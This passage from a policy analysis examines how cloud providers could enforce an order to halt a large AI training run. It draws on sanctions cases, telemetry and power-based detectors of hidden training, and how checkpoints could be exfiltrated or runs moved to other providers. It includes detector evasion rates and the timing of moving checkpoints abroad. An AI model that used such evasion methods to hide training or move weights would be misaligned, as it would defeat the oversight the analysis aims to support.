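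The legal design of these sanctions would suit an AI emergency better than their timetable would. An executive order President Biden signed in April 2022 let the Treasury ban categories of services as needed. Two years later, OFAC could add cloud services in a short document, without another presidential order. If a President signed a similar order on AI in advance, OFAC could later ban the supply of training computing to Customer C with immediate effect. C could still challenge the ban in court, but the administration would already have declared the emergency and settled the wording.

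### The International Criminal Court's prosecutor

President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague on 6 February 2025, after its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. His order named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, as a target and threatened penalties for anyone who gave him "financial, material, or technological support".

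By mid-May, Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail, according to court staff interviewed by Quell (2025) in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*. No public source gives the exact date, but the cut-off came at most 98 days after Trump's order.

Microsoft (2025) disputed the claim that it had cut off the court, telling Danish media that it had never suspended its services to the ICC itself. It said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". These statements are consistent with the staff's account that Khan lost his email, but they do not establish who made the decision.

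Microsoft has given different accounts of how Khan's email came to be suspended. It said that the email was suspended in consultation with the ICC and that it had since changed its policy (Satariano and Smialek, 2025). In February 2026 a Microsoft official, Hugh Milward, told a UK parliamentary committee that the ICC had made the decision, "not Microsoft". Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later asked Parliament to correct the record. Milward also said that Microsoft had discussed the matter with both the US government and the court.

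An order to stop a training run could cause the same confusion. The hyperscaler might ask Customer C to shut down its own machines, so that both companies could avoid a legal dispute, and then describe the shutdown as C's decision. That would make it harder for C to sue and for outsiders to tell who had stopped the run.

The disconnection affected only one official's account, and the court kept its services. Other organisations went much further. Khan's British bank accounts were blocked, and two American human rights groups stopped working with the court. A senior employee at one of them told Quell that staff no longer replied to emails from ICC officials. A suspension order against one company could likewise lead its software suppliers and chip maintenance firms to withdraw, even from work that the order allowed.

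European critics regard Khan's case as proof that the United States can switch off foreign cloud services. The Future of Technology Institute, a think tank, called it an example of a "kill switch" in a 2026 study, according to the Croatian news site tportal. The case shows that a US sanctions order can affect one account at a European institution, but the term is too broad if it suggests that Microsoft shut down the whole court.

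### Nayara Energy in India

Two months later, Microsoft interrupted service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, because of European sanctions. The EU had sanctioned Nayara, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13%, on 18 July 2025. Around 22 July, Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from products it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services within about two days, before the court had to rule.

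Neither Indian nor US law required Microsoft to interrupt Nayara's service. Microsoft may have worried that its European companies or staff were helping to serve Nayara, much as an American parent company might worry about helping an Irish subsidiary serve Customer C. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason Microsoft reversed its decision, because interrupting service to one of India's large refiners also caused political embarrassment.

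Nayara's case suggests that a provider may need little time to cut off even a large customer once it decides to act. Nayara had thousands of employees, and it lost service roughly four days after the EU's announcement. The case also suggests that a customer supported by a court and a government can get its service back quickly, at least when the provider's own government has not issued an order.

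### What the contract allows without an order

Providers can also suspend customers under their own contracts. AWS's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it decides the customer's use creates a security risk or could expose AWS to liability. AWS may also end the agreement to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". Google Cloud's standard terms allow immediate suspension if Google reasonably believes the law requires it. Microsoft's terms let it suspend customers who break its acceptable use rules.

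The AWS agreement uses the word "requests", and a request does not have to be a binding order. If an official telephoned AWS and asked it to suspend Customer A, AWS could claim a contractual right to do so even if no sanctions law applied. But a company renting 16,000 chips would probably negotiate its own contract, and might insist on advance notice, a written legal order or time to retrieve its files.

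In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS used such terms to suspend Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, with little more than a day's notice. AWS did so because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler stayed offline for about a month while it looked for another host.

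In 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from the Israeli military under its own rules. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review on 15 August. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled some of the defence ministry's storage and AI services. No US sanctions were involved, and Israel was a US ally.

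Microsoft examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence of Azure storage use in the Netherlands and of AI service use. It says it did not read the ministry's files. A cloud provider could investigate a large training run in the same way, without examining the model.

The announcement came 41 days after the review began. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. A checkpoint of a few terabytes would be much easier to move. A provider that investigated for several weeks before restricting access could therefore stop the computation but lose any chance to hold the checkpoint.

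### How sanctioned customers went unnoticed

Companies have also served sanctioned customers for years without noticing. Amazon's apparent violations ran from November 2011 to October 2018. They concerned its shopping websites, and OFAC's release does not mention AWS. Amazon's screening software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", for example, because it recognised neither the city nor the alternative spelling of Crimea. In several hundred cases it also missed correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN list.

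OFAC (2023) describes a case closer to cloud computing. Between July 2012 and April 2019, Microsoft and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries used servers in the United States and Ireland to sell or activate software, or supply related services, for sanctioned customers. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations worth about $12.1 million, of which 1,252 involved its Russia and Ukraine sanctions. More than 100 sanctioned persons benefited.

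| | Amazon, 2020 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of apparent violations | OFAC gave no total | 1,339 |
| Value of the transactions | About $269,000 | About $12.1 million |
| Maximum OFAC penalty | About $1.038 billion | About $405 million |
| Amount paid to OFAC | $134,523 | $2,980,266 |
| Main cause | Screening software missed names, places and spellings | Resellers hid customers, and Microsoft missed owners and list changes |

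BIS fined Microsoft a separate $624,013 but agreed to subtract $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement. Microsoft paid the two agencies a little over $3.3 million in total, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3M in Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023). Both companies had reported their own violations, and OFAC judged neither case egregious, so it charged them far less than the legal maximum.

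Microsoft often did not know who was using its products because it sold through resellers. Microsoft Ireland billed a reseller, which sold the licences to the final customer, and some resellers did not name that customer. Some Russian employees hid customers' identities. After OFAC sanctioned the construction company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening rejected one of that company's subsidiaries. Employees then placed the subsidiary's orders under a false name.

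Even when Microsoft had the necessary facts, its systems did not always combine them. It kept names, addresses and tax numbers in different databases. It failed to match some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and it overlooked companies that were blocked only because of their owners. In some cases it was also late to check existing customers after OFAC changed the SDN list.

Microsoft has since moved to continuous screening and built an investigation team that works in 16 languages. It has also updated what OFAC calls its "suspension and shutdown" procedures, which it uses to disable access once it finds a sanctioned customer. These changes should make a future cut-off faster, although OFAC does not say in its release how long one takes.

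Customer A could be similarly hard to find if it rented its 16,000 chips through five resellers, each using a different company name. The customer checks that BIS introduced in November 2026 could help.

A 2025 case suggests that resale and repeated sign-ups are still a problem. Funnull Technology, a Philippines-based company, supplied internet infrastructure to investment scams and used addresses on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. After a news report in January, Amazon and Microsoft promised to remove it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that by late May, the security firm Silent Push no longer found Funnull on Microsoft's network but still found it on Amazon's every day. Amazon replied that it had stopped hundreds of attempts by Funnull that year.

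The United States sanctioned Funnull and its alleged operator, Liu Lizhi, on 29 May. KrebsOnSecurity found that Liu still had accounts at PayPal, GitHub, Facebook and other American companies five weeks later. GitHub had locked some of his accounts, but other people could still read the public code in them. LinkedIn removed his profile within hours of a journalist's question. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, said banks have well-developed systems for cutting off sanctioned people, while technology companies may do much less, especially for free accounts.

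### Speed, accuracy and reversal

The time from an order to a cut-off has varied from a few days to several months, even among large technology companies.

| Case | Starting point | End of access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe in Venezuela | US order, 5 August 2019 | 28 October 2019, as planned | 84 days |
| Business cloud services in Russia | US determination, 12 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 92 days |
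| ICC prosecutor's email | US order, 6 February 2025 | By 15 May 2025 | At most 98 days |
| Nayara Energy | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | About 22 July 2025 | About 4 days |
| Israeli military unit | Microsoft's review, 15 August 2025 | Announced on 25 September 2025 | 41 days |

Most of these intervals are weak evidence of how fast a provider could disable an account. OFAC gave customers in Russia three months, Adobe chose its own deadline, and Microsoft spent weeks talking to the ICC. LinkedIn's reaction to a journalist's question is better evidence of technical speed, although removing a profile is much simpler than stopping a training run.

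According to a Swedish estimate cited by tportal, American cloud software could keep working for up to 30 days after sanctions, until its licences expired. That may be realistic for software that needs only an occasional licence check, but it is a poor estimate for the Irish case, where the hyperscaler operates the machines and could suspend workloads without waiting for licences to expire.

Providers have applied sanctions both too broadly and too narrowly. Adobe planned to cut off a whole country when the order targeted only its government, while Microsoft supplied more than 100 sanctioned persons over seven years. An order that named Customer A and listed its accounts would make either error unlikely, but one covering "any customer training an advanced model" would force the provider to judge thousands of workloads from incomplete records.

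Providers have usually restored service quickly once the legal obstacle was gone. Adobe promised to do so within a week, and after the United States eased its sanctions on Syria, GitHub expected to restore full access for developers there in about a week. Getting permission could take much longer, as it did for GitHub in Iran, where the wait was 17 months. For a company in the middle of a training run, a wait that long would be close to a permanent ban, since competitors would have released several newer models in the meantime.

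### Why no case involved a large training run

None of these cases seems to have involved a large training run, mainly because sanctions and AI restrictions had different targets. OFAC mostly targeted governments, oil companies, officials and criminals, who used American technology companies for email, storage, design software and websites. The Chinese companies that rented large numbers of AI chips abroad were mostly not on the SDN list. The US government tried to slow them with export controls, but until November 2026 BIS did not generally treat renting out a chip as an export. A hyperscaler in Ireland could therefore keep serving Customer A without violating sanctions or export controls.

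Large training runs were also rare for most of this period. Few companies could pay for thousands of advanced chips, and providers normally checked such customers before signing a contract. Sanctioned oil companies had little reason to train a leading AI model, and scam operators needed internet addresses more than computing power.

The existing routine would still help with the early stages of a suspension order, because providers know how to check a company's ownership, freeze its account and withhold its files. But while locking a user out of an email account ends the service, a training job can keep running with no one logged in. If the hyperscaler only locked Customer A's engineers out of their account, the 16,000 chips in Ireland could keep training the model.

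## How a provider stops a running workload, and how long it takes

A provider that wants to do more than delay a training run has to halt the machines and hold the checkpoint. No hyperscaler seems to have published how long this would take for a large customer. Cloud companies do publish how individual machines stop, and the June 2026 order gives some idea of how long lawyers and managers take. The timetable below combines the two for the simplest version of the Irish case, in which a written order names Customer A and the hyperscaler runs the region itself. "Documented" marks a time that a provider or a study has published, and "estimated" marks one inferred from how the step works.

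| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | 1 to 4 hours | Estimated |
| Finding the customer's accounts | Minutes for accounts it has declared, hours or days for hidden ones | Estimated |
| Finding the machines | Minutes | Estimated |
| Disabling credentials | Minutes | Estimated |
| Halting the machines | About 10 minutes for most, up to several hours for any that get stuck | Partly documented, for single machines |
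| Freezing storage | Minutes to an hour | Estimated |
| Checking that the machines have stopped | Seconds for power to fall, up to an hour to check every server | Documented for power, otherwise estimated |
| Preventing a restart elsewhere | Under an hour at the same provider, no fixed end at others | Estimated |

Some of these steps can overlap. For example, engineers can list A's machines while lawyers are still reading the order. A provider that had never done this might therefore need two to five hours from receiving the order to confirming the stop, with most of that time spent on human decisions. Anthropic needed about four hours and forty minutes in June. A provider that had rehearsed the procedure and agreed the wording of the order with officials in advance could probably finish within an hour.

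### Reading the order and finding the accounts

The lawyers first have to check that the order is genuine, since a forged one would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor. They then work out which company in the group it binds, whether it demands a halt or only forbids further service, and whether it covers stored files. Questions about Irish law could take days to answer. A provider facing criminal penalties in the United States would probably stop the machines first and argue about Irish law afterwards.

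Large customers often have several accounts, for instance one for research and another for products. If the customer has linked them so that one company pays all the bills, the provider can list them at once. It can find others by comparing records. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) lists what a US provider would have had to collect about each foreign customer, including:

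- every business name it uses;
- its card numbers and other means of payment;
- the internet addresses from which it manages the account;
- anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it.

Two accounts that share a payment card and IP addresses probably belong to the same customer. The proposed rule would also have required foreign resellers to collect these details. Without that requirement, a provider might have to ask a reseller who its clients are and wait for an answer.

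A customer could also spread one run across accounts in different names. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises regulators to assume that a provider's apparently separate customers may all be working for one actor. A run split this way is hard to hide inside a single region, because servers that share a training run have to exchange results at every step. The provider can see that traffic and use it to trace the run from server to server, whatever names are on the accounts.

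### What a provider knows about a customer's work

If an order names the customer, the provider can stop all of that customer's machines without knowing what they are doing. An order against "any large training run" requires the provider to distinguish training from other work, normally without reading anyone's code.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to enforce rules on money laundering. From interviews with six providers and a review of privacy policies, they worked out what a provider can observe:

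- **Billing records** give the type and number of machines and the hours of use, and customers can hardly falsify them.
- **Cluster data** include power use and traffic between servers, which providers collect to keep the service healthy.
- **Server data** show how busy each chip and its memory are, and some providers collect them.
- **Code, training data and settings** belong to the customer, and providers do not normally inspect them.

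Heim and colleagues judged it "highly feasible" to cut off an account, but not to block a particular model, because the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data to recognise the model.

A provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of a run from billing records alone. It multiplies the chips' combined peak speed by how long the customer has them and by the share of peak speed that training usually reaches. At 34%, the share Heim and colleagues assumed in one example, 16,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The customer might have divided that total among many small runs or used it to answer queries, so the provider needs other evidence to determine whether it was one large training run.

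Network traffic and power use can help a provider tell training from inference. In a large training run, the servers exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the internet, whereas a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers. Training also makes thousands of chips draw their maximum power at the same moment. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a finding that training therefore leaves only about 3% of a data centre's power capacity to spare, compared with about 21% for inference. Numerical precision is a less useful sign, because some developers now train with low-precision numbers, which used to be more typical of inference.

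### How accurately instruments recognise training

When Heim and colleagues wrote, classifiers (programs that sort workloads into types) had reached 95% accuracy on research data. They warned that researchers had produced most of that data themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected when a cloud customer tries to hide it and controls its own programs but not the provider's software or hardware. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but it mistook 3.06% of other work for training. They then spent five rounds inventing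 disguises for training and improving the classifier against them. Accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. The classifier recognised training spread over several chips at least 99.6% of the time. This is encouraging for large runs, but the largest of these tests used only eight chips.

A provider can trust such readings as long as it controls the software that collects them. A customer who controls the whole server could replace them with false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. The four methods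 they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), other researchers repeated the analysis on the same recordings and reached only about 91% accuracy. They also made new recordings and used them to test the version that Gargiulo and Kulp had strengthened against disguises. That version labelled every sample of prefill, the stage in which a finished model reads a user's prompt, as training, so a provider that relied on it could shut down a chatbot by mistake.

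A single power meter for a whole building may also be enough to detect a training run. The chips in a run compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a program that looks for this rhythm. Because the rhythm drifts, the program divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces, finds the strongest rhythm in each, and checks whether these form one slowly changing line. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the readings were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm.

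In a first emergency, the results for undisguised training matter most, because few customers have had a reason to hide a training run from their provider. Very few customers rent 16,000 connected chips, so the provider could list them from its billing records, use the instruments to rank them, and call the ones it was unsure about. Customers would disguise their runs more often once governments had stopped a few.

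### Which commands work from outside Ireland

When Amazon planned its second region, in Ireland, it considered running its regions as one seamless worldwide network but chose to keep them separate, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). Each region has its own control plane. An engineer in Seattle can send a command to stop a machine in Dublin, but software in the Irish region carries it out.

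By contrast, according to AWS's *Global services*, customers' identities and permissions have one control plane for all ordinary commercial regions, in northern Virginia, while each region has its own system for checking log-ins. The services that manage accounts and groups of accounts also have a single home region. To disable A's credentials, the provider would therefore make the change in Virginia, and it would then spread to Ireland.

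A's chips would keep running without its engineers, because a machine does not depend on the control plane once it has started, as AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in US-EAST-1* explains. Amazon designed its cloud this way so that a fault in Virginia would not take customers' systems in Dublin offline. For the same reason, cutting the cables between the United States and Ireland would not stop a run. Technicians in Dublin could still halt the machines through the region's own control plane if they could log in without systems in Virginia.

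These documents describe the commands that customers use. AWS does not publish its internal tools, which may be more powerful. Other hyperscalers may divide the work differently. The time of day when an order arrives should matter little, because hyperscalers usually pass support from one part of the world to another as the working day ends, according to Computer Weekly.

### Halting 2,000 servers

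AI chips commonly come eight to a server, so A's run would occupy about 2,000 servers. The provider should first block A from starting new machines, because training software often replaces a failed server automatically. The provider can then send the stop command to all 2,000 servers at once.

If a single machine does not stop normally, a forced stop first gives its operating system a chance to close down and save data from memory to disk, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance stop issues*. If that takes too long, the machine shuts down without saving. AWS tells customers to ask for help if the machine is still on after ten minutes. If a machine gets stuck while a customer is deleting it, AWS forces it off within a few hours. Machines with AI chips need extra cleanup, according to AWS's *Why do my GPU and bare metal Amazon EC2 instances*, but AWS does not say how much time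 this adds.

Training would end before all the servers had stopped. When the first few servers disappeared, the rest would sit idle until A's software reorganised the run without the missing ones, and the provider would be stopping the remaining servers in the meantime. If 1% of the servers got stuck for several hours, A would still have 20 servers with 160 chips, far too few to continue the run at a useful speed. The provider could stall the run even faster by cutting the network between A's servers, and then switch them off more slowly.

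A customer can also delay the stop by having its machines run programs as they shut down. Such a program could send the latest checkpoint to another country. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports force terminate for EC2 instances* (2025) warns that a forced shutdown may skip these programs. The provider could therefore prevent the transfer by forcing the machines off, but this could damage files they were writing.

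### How quickly the checkpoint could leave

Stopping a machine does not erase or lock its disks. According to AWS's *StopInstances* documentation, the disks keep their data, and the customer continues to pay for them. Freezing storage is therefore a separate step, and it may matter more to a suspension order than stopping the machine.

Suppose A saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A halt at a random moment then loses 15 minutes of work on average, which on 16,000 chips is 4,000 chip-hours. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, the lost work costs $8,000, about 1% of what A pays the provider each day.

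A checkpoint for a model of 830 billion parameters is roughly ten terabytes, or 80,000 gigabits. A link of 100 gigabits per second could carry it out of Ireland in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the provider halted the chips at noon but didn't freeze storage until 1 p.m., the link could carry out four complete checkpoints in that hour. An order that stops the chips but leaves storage open may therefore only move the run to another location.

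The provider should therefore block outgoing traffic before doing anything to the machines. It could then let A's software save a final checkpoint inside the region, and after that halt the chips and lock the files. This would take a few minutes longer than switching everything off, but A would lose almost no work if officials later allowed the run to resume.

This works only if A has not prepared for a shutdown. A cautious customer could send every new checkpoint abroad as soon as it was saved, using less than half the capacity of the same link. Its latest foreign copy would never be more than about 45 minutes old. The provider could also freeze that copy if it were in another of the provider's regions, but not if another company held it. Providers measure the data leaving their clusters, so the provider could at least tell officials that large transfers had left every half hour.

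### Checking the stop, and stopping a restart

The provider can confirm the halt from its own records, which list each machine as running or stopped. It can also check independently of those records by measuring power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that when many AI chips fall idle, a data centre's power use drops within seconds towards 20–25% of its full level. If each of A's chips accounts for 1.1 kilowatts, the value Kimpson and colleagues used in their simulation, the run draws about 17.6 megawatts and would fall to around 4. Training also causes similar short dips, so the provider should check that the drop lasts.

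Officials might not want to rely on the provider's word that the run had stopped, and a foreign government that had agreed to the halt probably wouldn't want to either. A meter the operator could not tamper with would help, particularly if somebody tried to restart the run secretly in the same building. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm of training, then simulated 24-hour runs with the most effective one, which varies the amount of work in each step. Even its strongest form escaped detection in only 13% of runs, and in a small experiment it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model.

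The provider can easily stop A from restarting the workload on its cloud if it blocks A's whole group of accounts in every region. But the block may not extend to every cloud that carries the provider's name. AWS's *Partitions* explains that its Chinese regions and its US government regions have separate identity systems, so log-ins from one do not work in another. If A also had an account in AWS's Chinese regions, the provider would have to suspend it separately.

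The larger gap is that A could move its work to another company. A ten-terabyte file moves in minutes, but 16,000 connected chips are much harder to replace, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as the least portable kind of AI work for this reason. If A had already reserved a similar cluster elsewhere, it might resume within a day or so. If it could find only 4,000 chips, the remaining work would take at least four times as long. A could also train with one provider for a while and then move the checkpoint to the next, so that no single company saw the whole run. To prevent this, officials would have to send the order to every large provider at once, and they could not easily compel a foreign company with no American business.

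### Who controls the machines

The timetable assumes that A rents ordinary virtual machines, but large AI customers often have other arrangements, and the arrangement determines who can physically carry out an order.

| Arrangement | What the provider controls | Who can stop the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Rented virtual machines | The hardware and the software that divides it among customers | The provider, remotely |
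| Whole servers leased without the provider's software | Power, network and usually a separate management chip | The provider, remotely in most cases |
| A cluster dedicated to one customer | Power and network, and whatever software the contract leaves to it | The provider or the customer |
| A building with space and power only | Electricity, cooling and doors | The customer remotely, or the landlord on site |

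With virtual machines, the customer's programs run on top of the provider's software, so those programs cannot prevent a shutdown. On a leased server, the customer controls the operating system and could ignore a shutdown request. But most servers contain a small management computer that can switch the power off anyway, and the provider normally keeps control of it. The provider therefore loses more of its ability to monitor the workload than to stop it. It can still see bills, electricity use and network traffic, but it cannot trust readings from the customer's own software.

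A dedicated cluster is in some ways the easiest to stop. All the machines belong to one customer's project, so the provider can shut down the whole cluster without sorting through thousands of other workloads. But the customer may have insisted on running the management software itself, perhaps with its own staff in the building. The provider would then have to cut the network or power. If a local operator ran the cluster, the American company might not be able to do even that.

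A company that supplies only space and power has no command for stopping a particular job. Its technicians can disconnect the network or open the circuit breakers for the customer's racks, which takes minutes once somebody is on site. A sudden power cut can damage disks and interrupt a checkpoint while the servers are writing it. The company also may not count as a cloud provider under the relevant rules. The Commerce Department's proposal covered leased whole servers as well as virtual ones, but it defined the service as computing, storage or networks, which does not obviously include supplying only space and power.

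If Customer B owned its chips and rented a hall from an Irish landlord, the hyperscaler would have no role, and US officials would have to order B itself to stop. Where the hyperscaler is the tenant, it can halt the machines without asking the landlord, but an Irish landlord could also cut the power if an Irish court ordered it.

### Mistakes, and restarting safely

Even if no one else uses A's servers, they may share storage systems, network switches and power circuits with those of other companies in the region. Cutting A's network at a shared switch could also disconnect a hospital or a bank, so the provider should act on individual servers where it can.

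An order that describes an activity could also lead a provider to stop the wrong customer's workload. If a provider applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 1,000 large workloads that were not training, it would wrongly flag about 31 of them. The provider could adjust the classifier to reduce these errors, but it would then miss more real training runs. Linking accounts through shared investors also causes errors, because an investor with 25% of two start-ups would appear in the records of both, even though neither controls the other.

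Less drastic measures would limit the harm while the provider checked. Heim and colleagues suggest stopping only the suspicious workload or reducing the number of chips available to the customer. The Commerce Department's proposal also provided for restricted permissions or closer monitoring for customers whose identity was in doubt. A provider could also block large outgoing transfers, then give each flagged customer an emergency telephone number and half an hour to explain itself.

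Restarting a run properly takes longer than stopping it. AWS advises checking the disks for damage after a forced stop. The newest checkpoint may be incomplete if the machines were writing it when they stopped, so the provider should keep several older ones.

The customer also needs its chips back to resume the run. A provider that stopped A's run for three weeks would be tempted to rent the 16,000 chips to somebody else, and might then not be able to put together a connected cluster of that size for months. An order meant to be temporary should specify whether the provider must keep the machines reserved and who pays for them. At the assumed price, three idle weeks would cost about $16 million.

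## Sovereign clouds and providers' promises to resist

The hyperscaler in the Irish case could stop Customer A's run within hours because it controls the machines and has strong reasons to obey a US order. Since 2025, American providers have tried to persuade European customers that such an order would not take effect so easily. They have promised to fight suspension orders in court, and they sell sovereign clouds, which are services built or operated so that a foreign government has less power over them.

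### What Microsoft promised in April 2025

On 30 April 2025, less than three months after Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court, Microsoft announced five commitments to Europe. In one, it promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations there, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available", including by suing.

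A company can contest an order while obeying it, and would normally have to obey in the meantime if it faced IEEPA's criminal penalties. If Microsoft sued, lost and shut the service down, it would have kept its promise. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company for its customers, also pointed out that the promise is only useful if the US government obeys its own courts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not address what would happen if the government ignored them.

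The promise also leaves out customers like those in Ireland. Microsoft made it legally binding in its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, so Customer C, a private company, could not enforce it. An order to stop one customer's training run also might not count as suspending "cloud operations in Europe", because the region would stay open for everyone else. Smith thought an order to suspend Microsoft's European operations was "exceedingly unlikely", according to the Atlantic Council, which hosted his speech. He may be right about an order that broad, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic was much narrower.

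Microsoft also promised, as a fallback, to store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services. Read literally, that plan would start only after Microsoft had gone to court and lost, not when the Treasury issued an order.

A later agreement seems to close this gap for some customers. In November 2025 Microsoft signed a contract with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP* reports that Delos would get access to the source code and take over affected customers' workloads. But Arvato Systems' *National cloud providers announce increased cooperation* describes this as an option for public-sector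 and regulated customers, which would probably exclude an ordinary AI developer. US officials might also try to use IEEPA to nullify Delos's rights to the code, though a German court might not recognise the attempt.

Google's promise covers more countries but uses milder wording. Gupta and Haridas write in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* that if a national government orders Google to suspend cloud operations provided from any country, the company will "seek to limit, modify, or object to" the order. In the contract for its European sovereign cloud, AWS (2025) promises to challenge improper demands for customers' content, but makes no similar promise about orders to stop a workload. It must give 12 months' notice before closing a region, unless the law requires the closure.

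### Three ways to build a sovereign cloud

The providers' engineering could hinder an order more than their promises could. Hyperscalers and their partners have used three main designs: a European company that the American parent owns, a local company that runs American software, and an installation with no outside connection.

| Service | Owner | Who employs the operators | Source of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
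| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German companies | An Amazon subsidiary in Germany | AWS's worldwide development teams |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as a minority shareholder | S3NS | Google |
| Bleu | Capgemini and Orange | Bleu | Microsoft |
| Delos | SAP | Delos | Microsoft |
| Google Cloud Air-Gapped | Google owns the software, and the customer hosts the system | Google or a partner, as the customer chooses | Google, without a network link |

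### A European company that Amazon owns

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It has its own identity, billing and account systems, whereas AWS's ordinary regions rely on systems in Virginia to manage customers' identities. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* claims "zero operational control outside of EU borders". If that is true, an engineer in Seattle could not remotely stop a machine in Brandenburg.

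The US government would then have to work through the company's chain of ownership. It could order Amazon to instruct the managing directors of the German parent company, who would instruct the operators. German law normally lets the owner of such a company give its directors binding instructions, although they need not follow unlawful ones. AWS has given the directors and an advisory board extra rights in the company's articles. But one of the two directors also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe, and three of the board's five members work for Amazon, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. Outsiders cannot know in advance whether the directors would refuse an instruction from Amazon.

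Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough* notes that Amazon remains the ultimate owner. An order modelled on the Iran rule for foreign subsidiaries would therefore apply to this cloud too. Amazon would face the penalty if the German directors refused to comply, and it could replace them.

If Amazon withdrew completely, the German staff would have the buildings, the machines and a copy of the source code, which they can use without asking the United States. AWS's contract describes the cloud as "designed to operate independently and indefinitely". But according to AWS's *Design approach*, the worldwide teams still develop the cloud's services, so after a split the European staff would have to find and fix every fault themselves. AWS also lets some internal measurements leave the EU for capacity planning and performance monitoring, so Amazon's American staff might notice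 a very large cluster that they could not switch off.

### European companies running American software

S3NS is further from American control because Google owns only a small part of it. The French defence and technology group Thales controls the company, which employs nearly 200 people in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Google supplies the software, but S3NS runs the cloud and can block an update or reverse a change Google has made. If the connection to Google ends, the system replaces its encryption keys so that Google cannot regain access. Google executives Gupta and Haridas say the design prevents Google from shutting down customers' workloads.

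S3NS is not a US person under OFAC's usual definition, so an IEEPA order to Google would bar Google from helping S3NS but would not require S3NS to stop anything. Google estimates that S3NS could operate without it for up to 12 months. Dave Beckett, an engineer who worked on the project at Google from 2023 to 2026, repeats that figure but attributes it to Google, so his account does not independently confirm it.

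*Sovereignty as an SRE problem* (Beckett, 2026) helps to explain why such a system might not last. Google's internal tools and instructions assumed that the people running a service could ask the people who had written it. To prepare S3NS, Google's staff took the on-call shifts that the French team would later take, used only the tools that team would have, and noted what was missing. This left S3NS with fewer problems to pass on to Google. But S3NS still cannot do some things that are routine for Google's staff, and deep changes to the software come from Google.

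His account also casts doubt on the usefulness of Microsoft's code in Switzerland. Google and S3NS needed years to prepare a new operator, even while cooperating. A partner with no trained staff that received Microsoft's code during a crisis could hardly take over a region of Microsoft's ordinary cloud within days.

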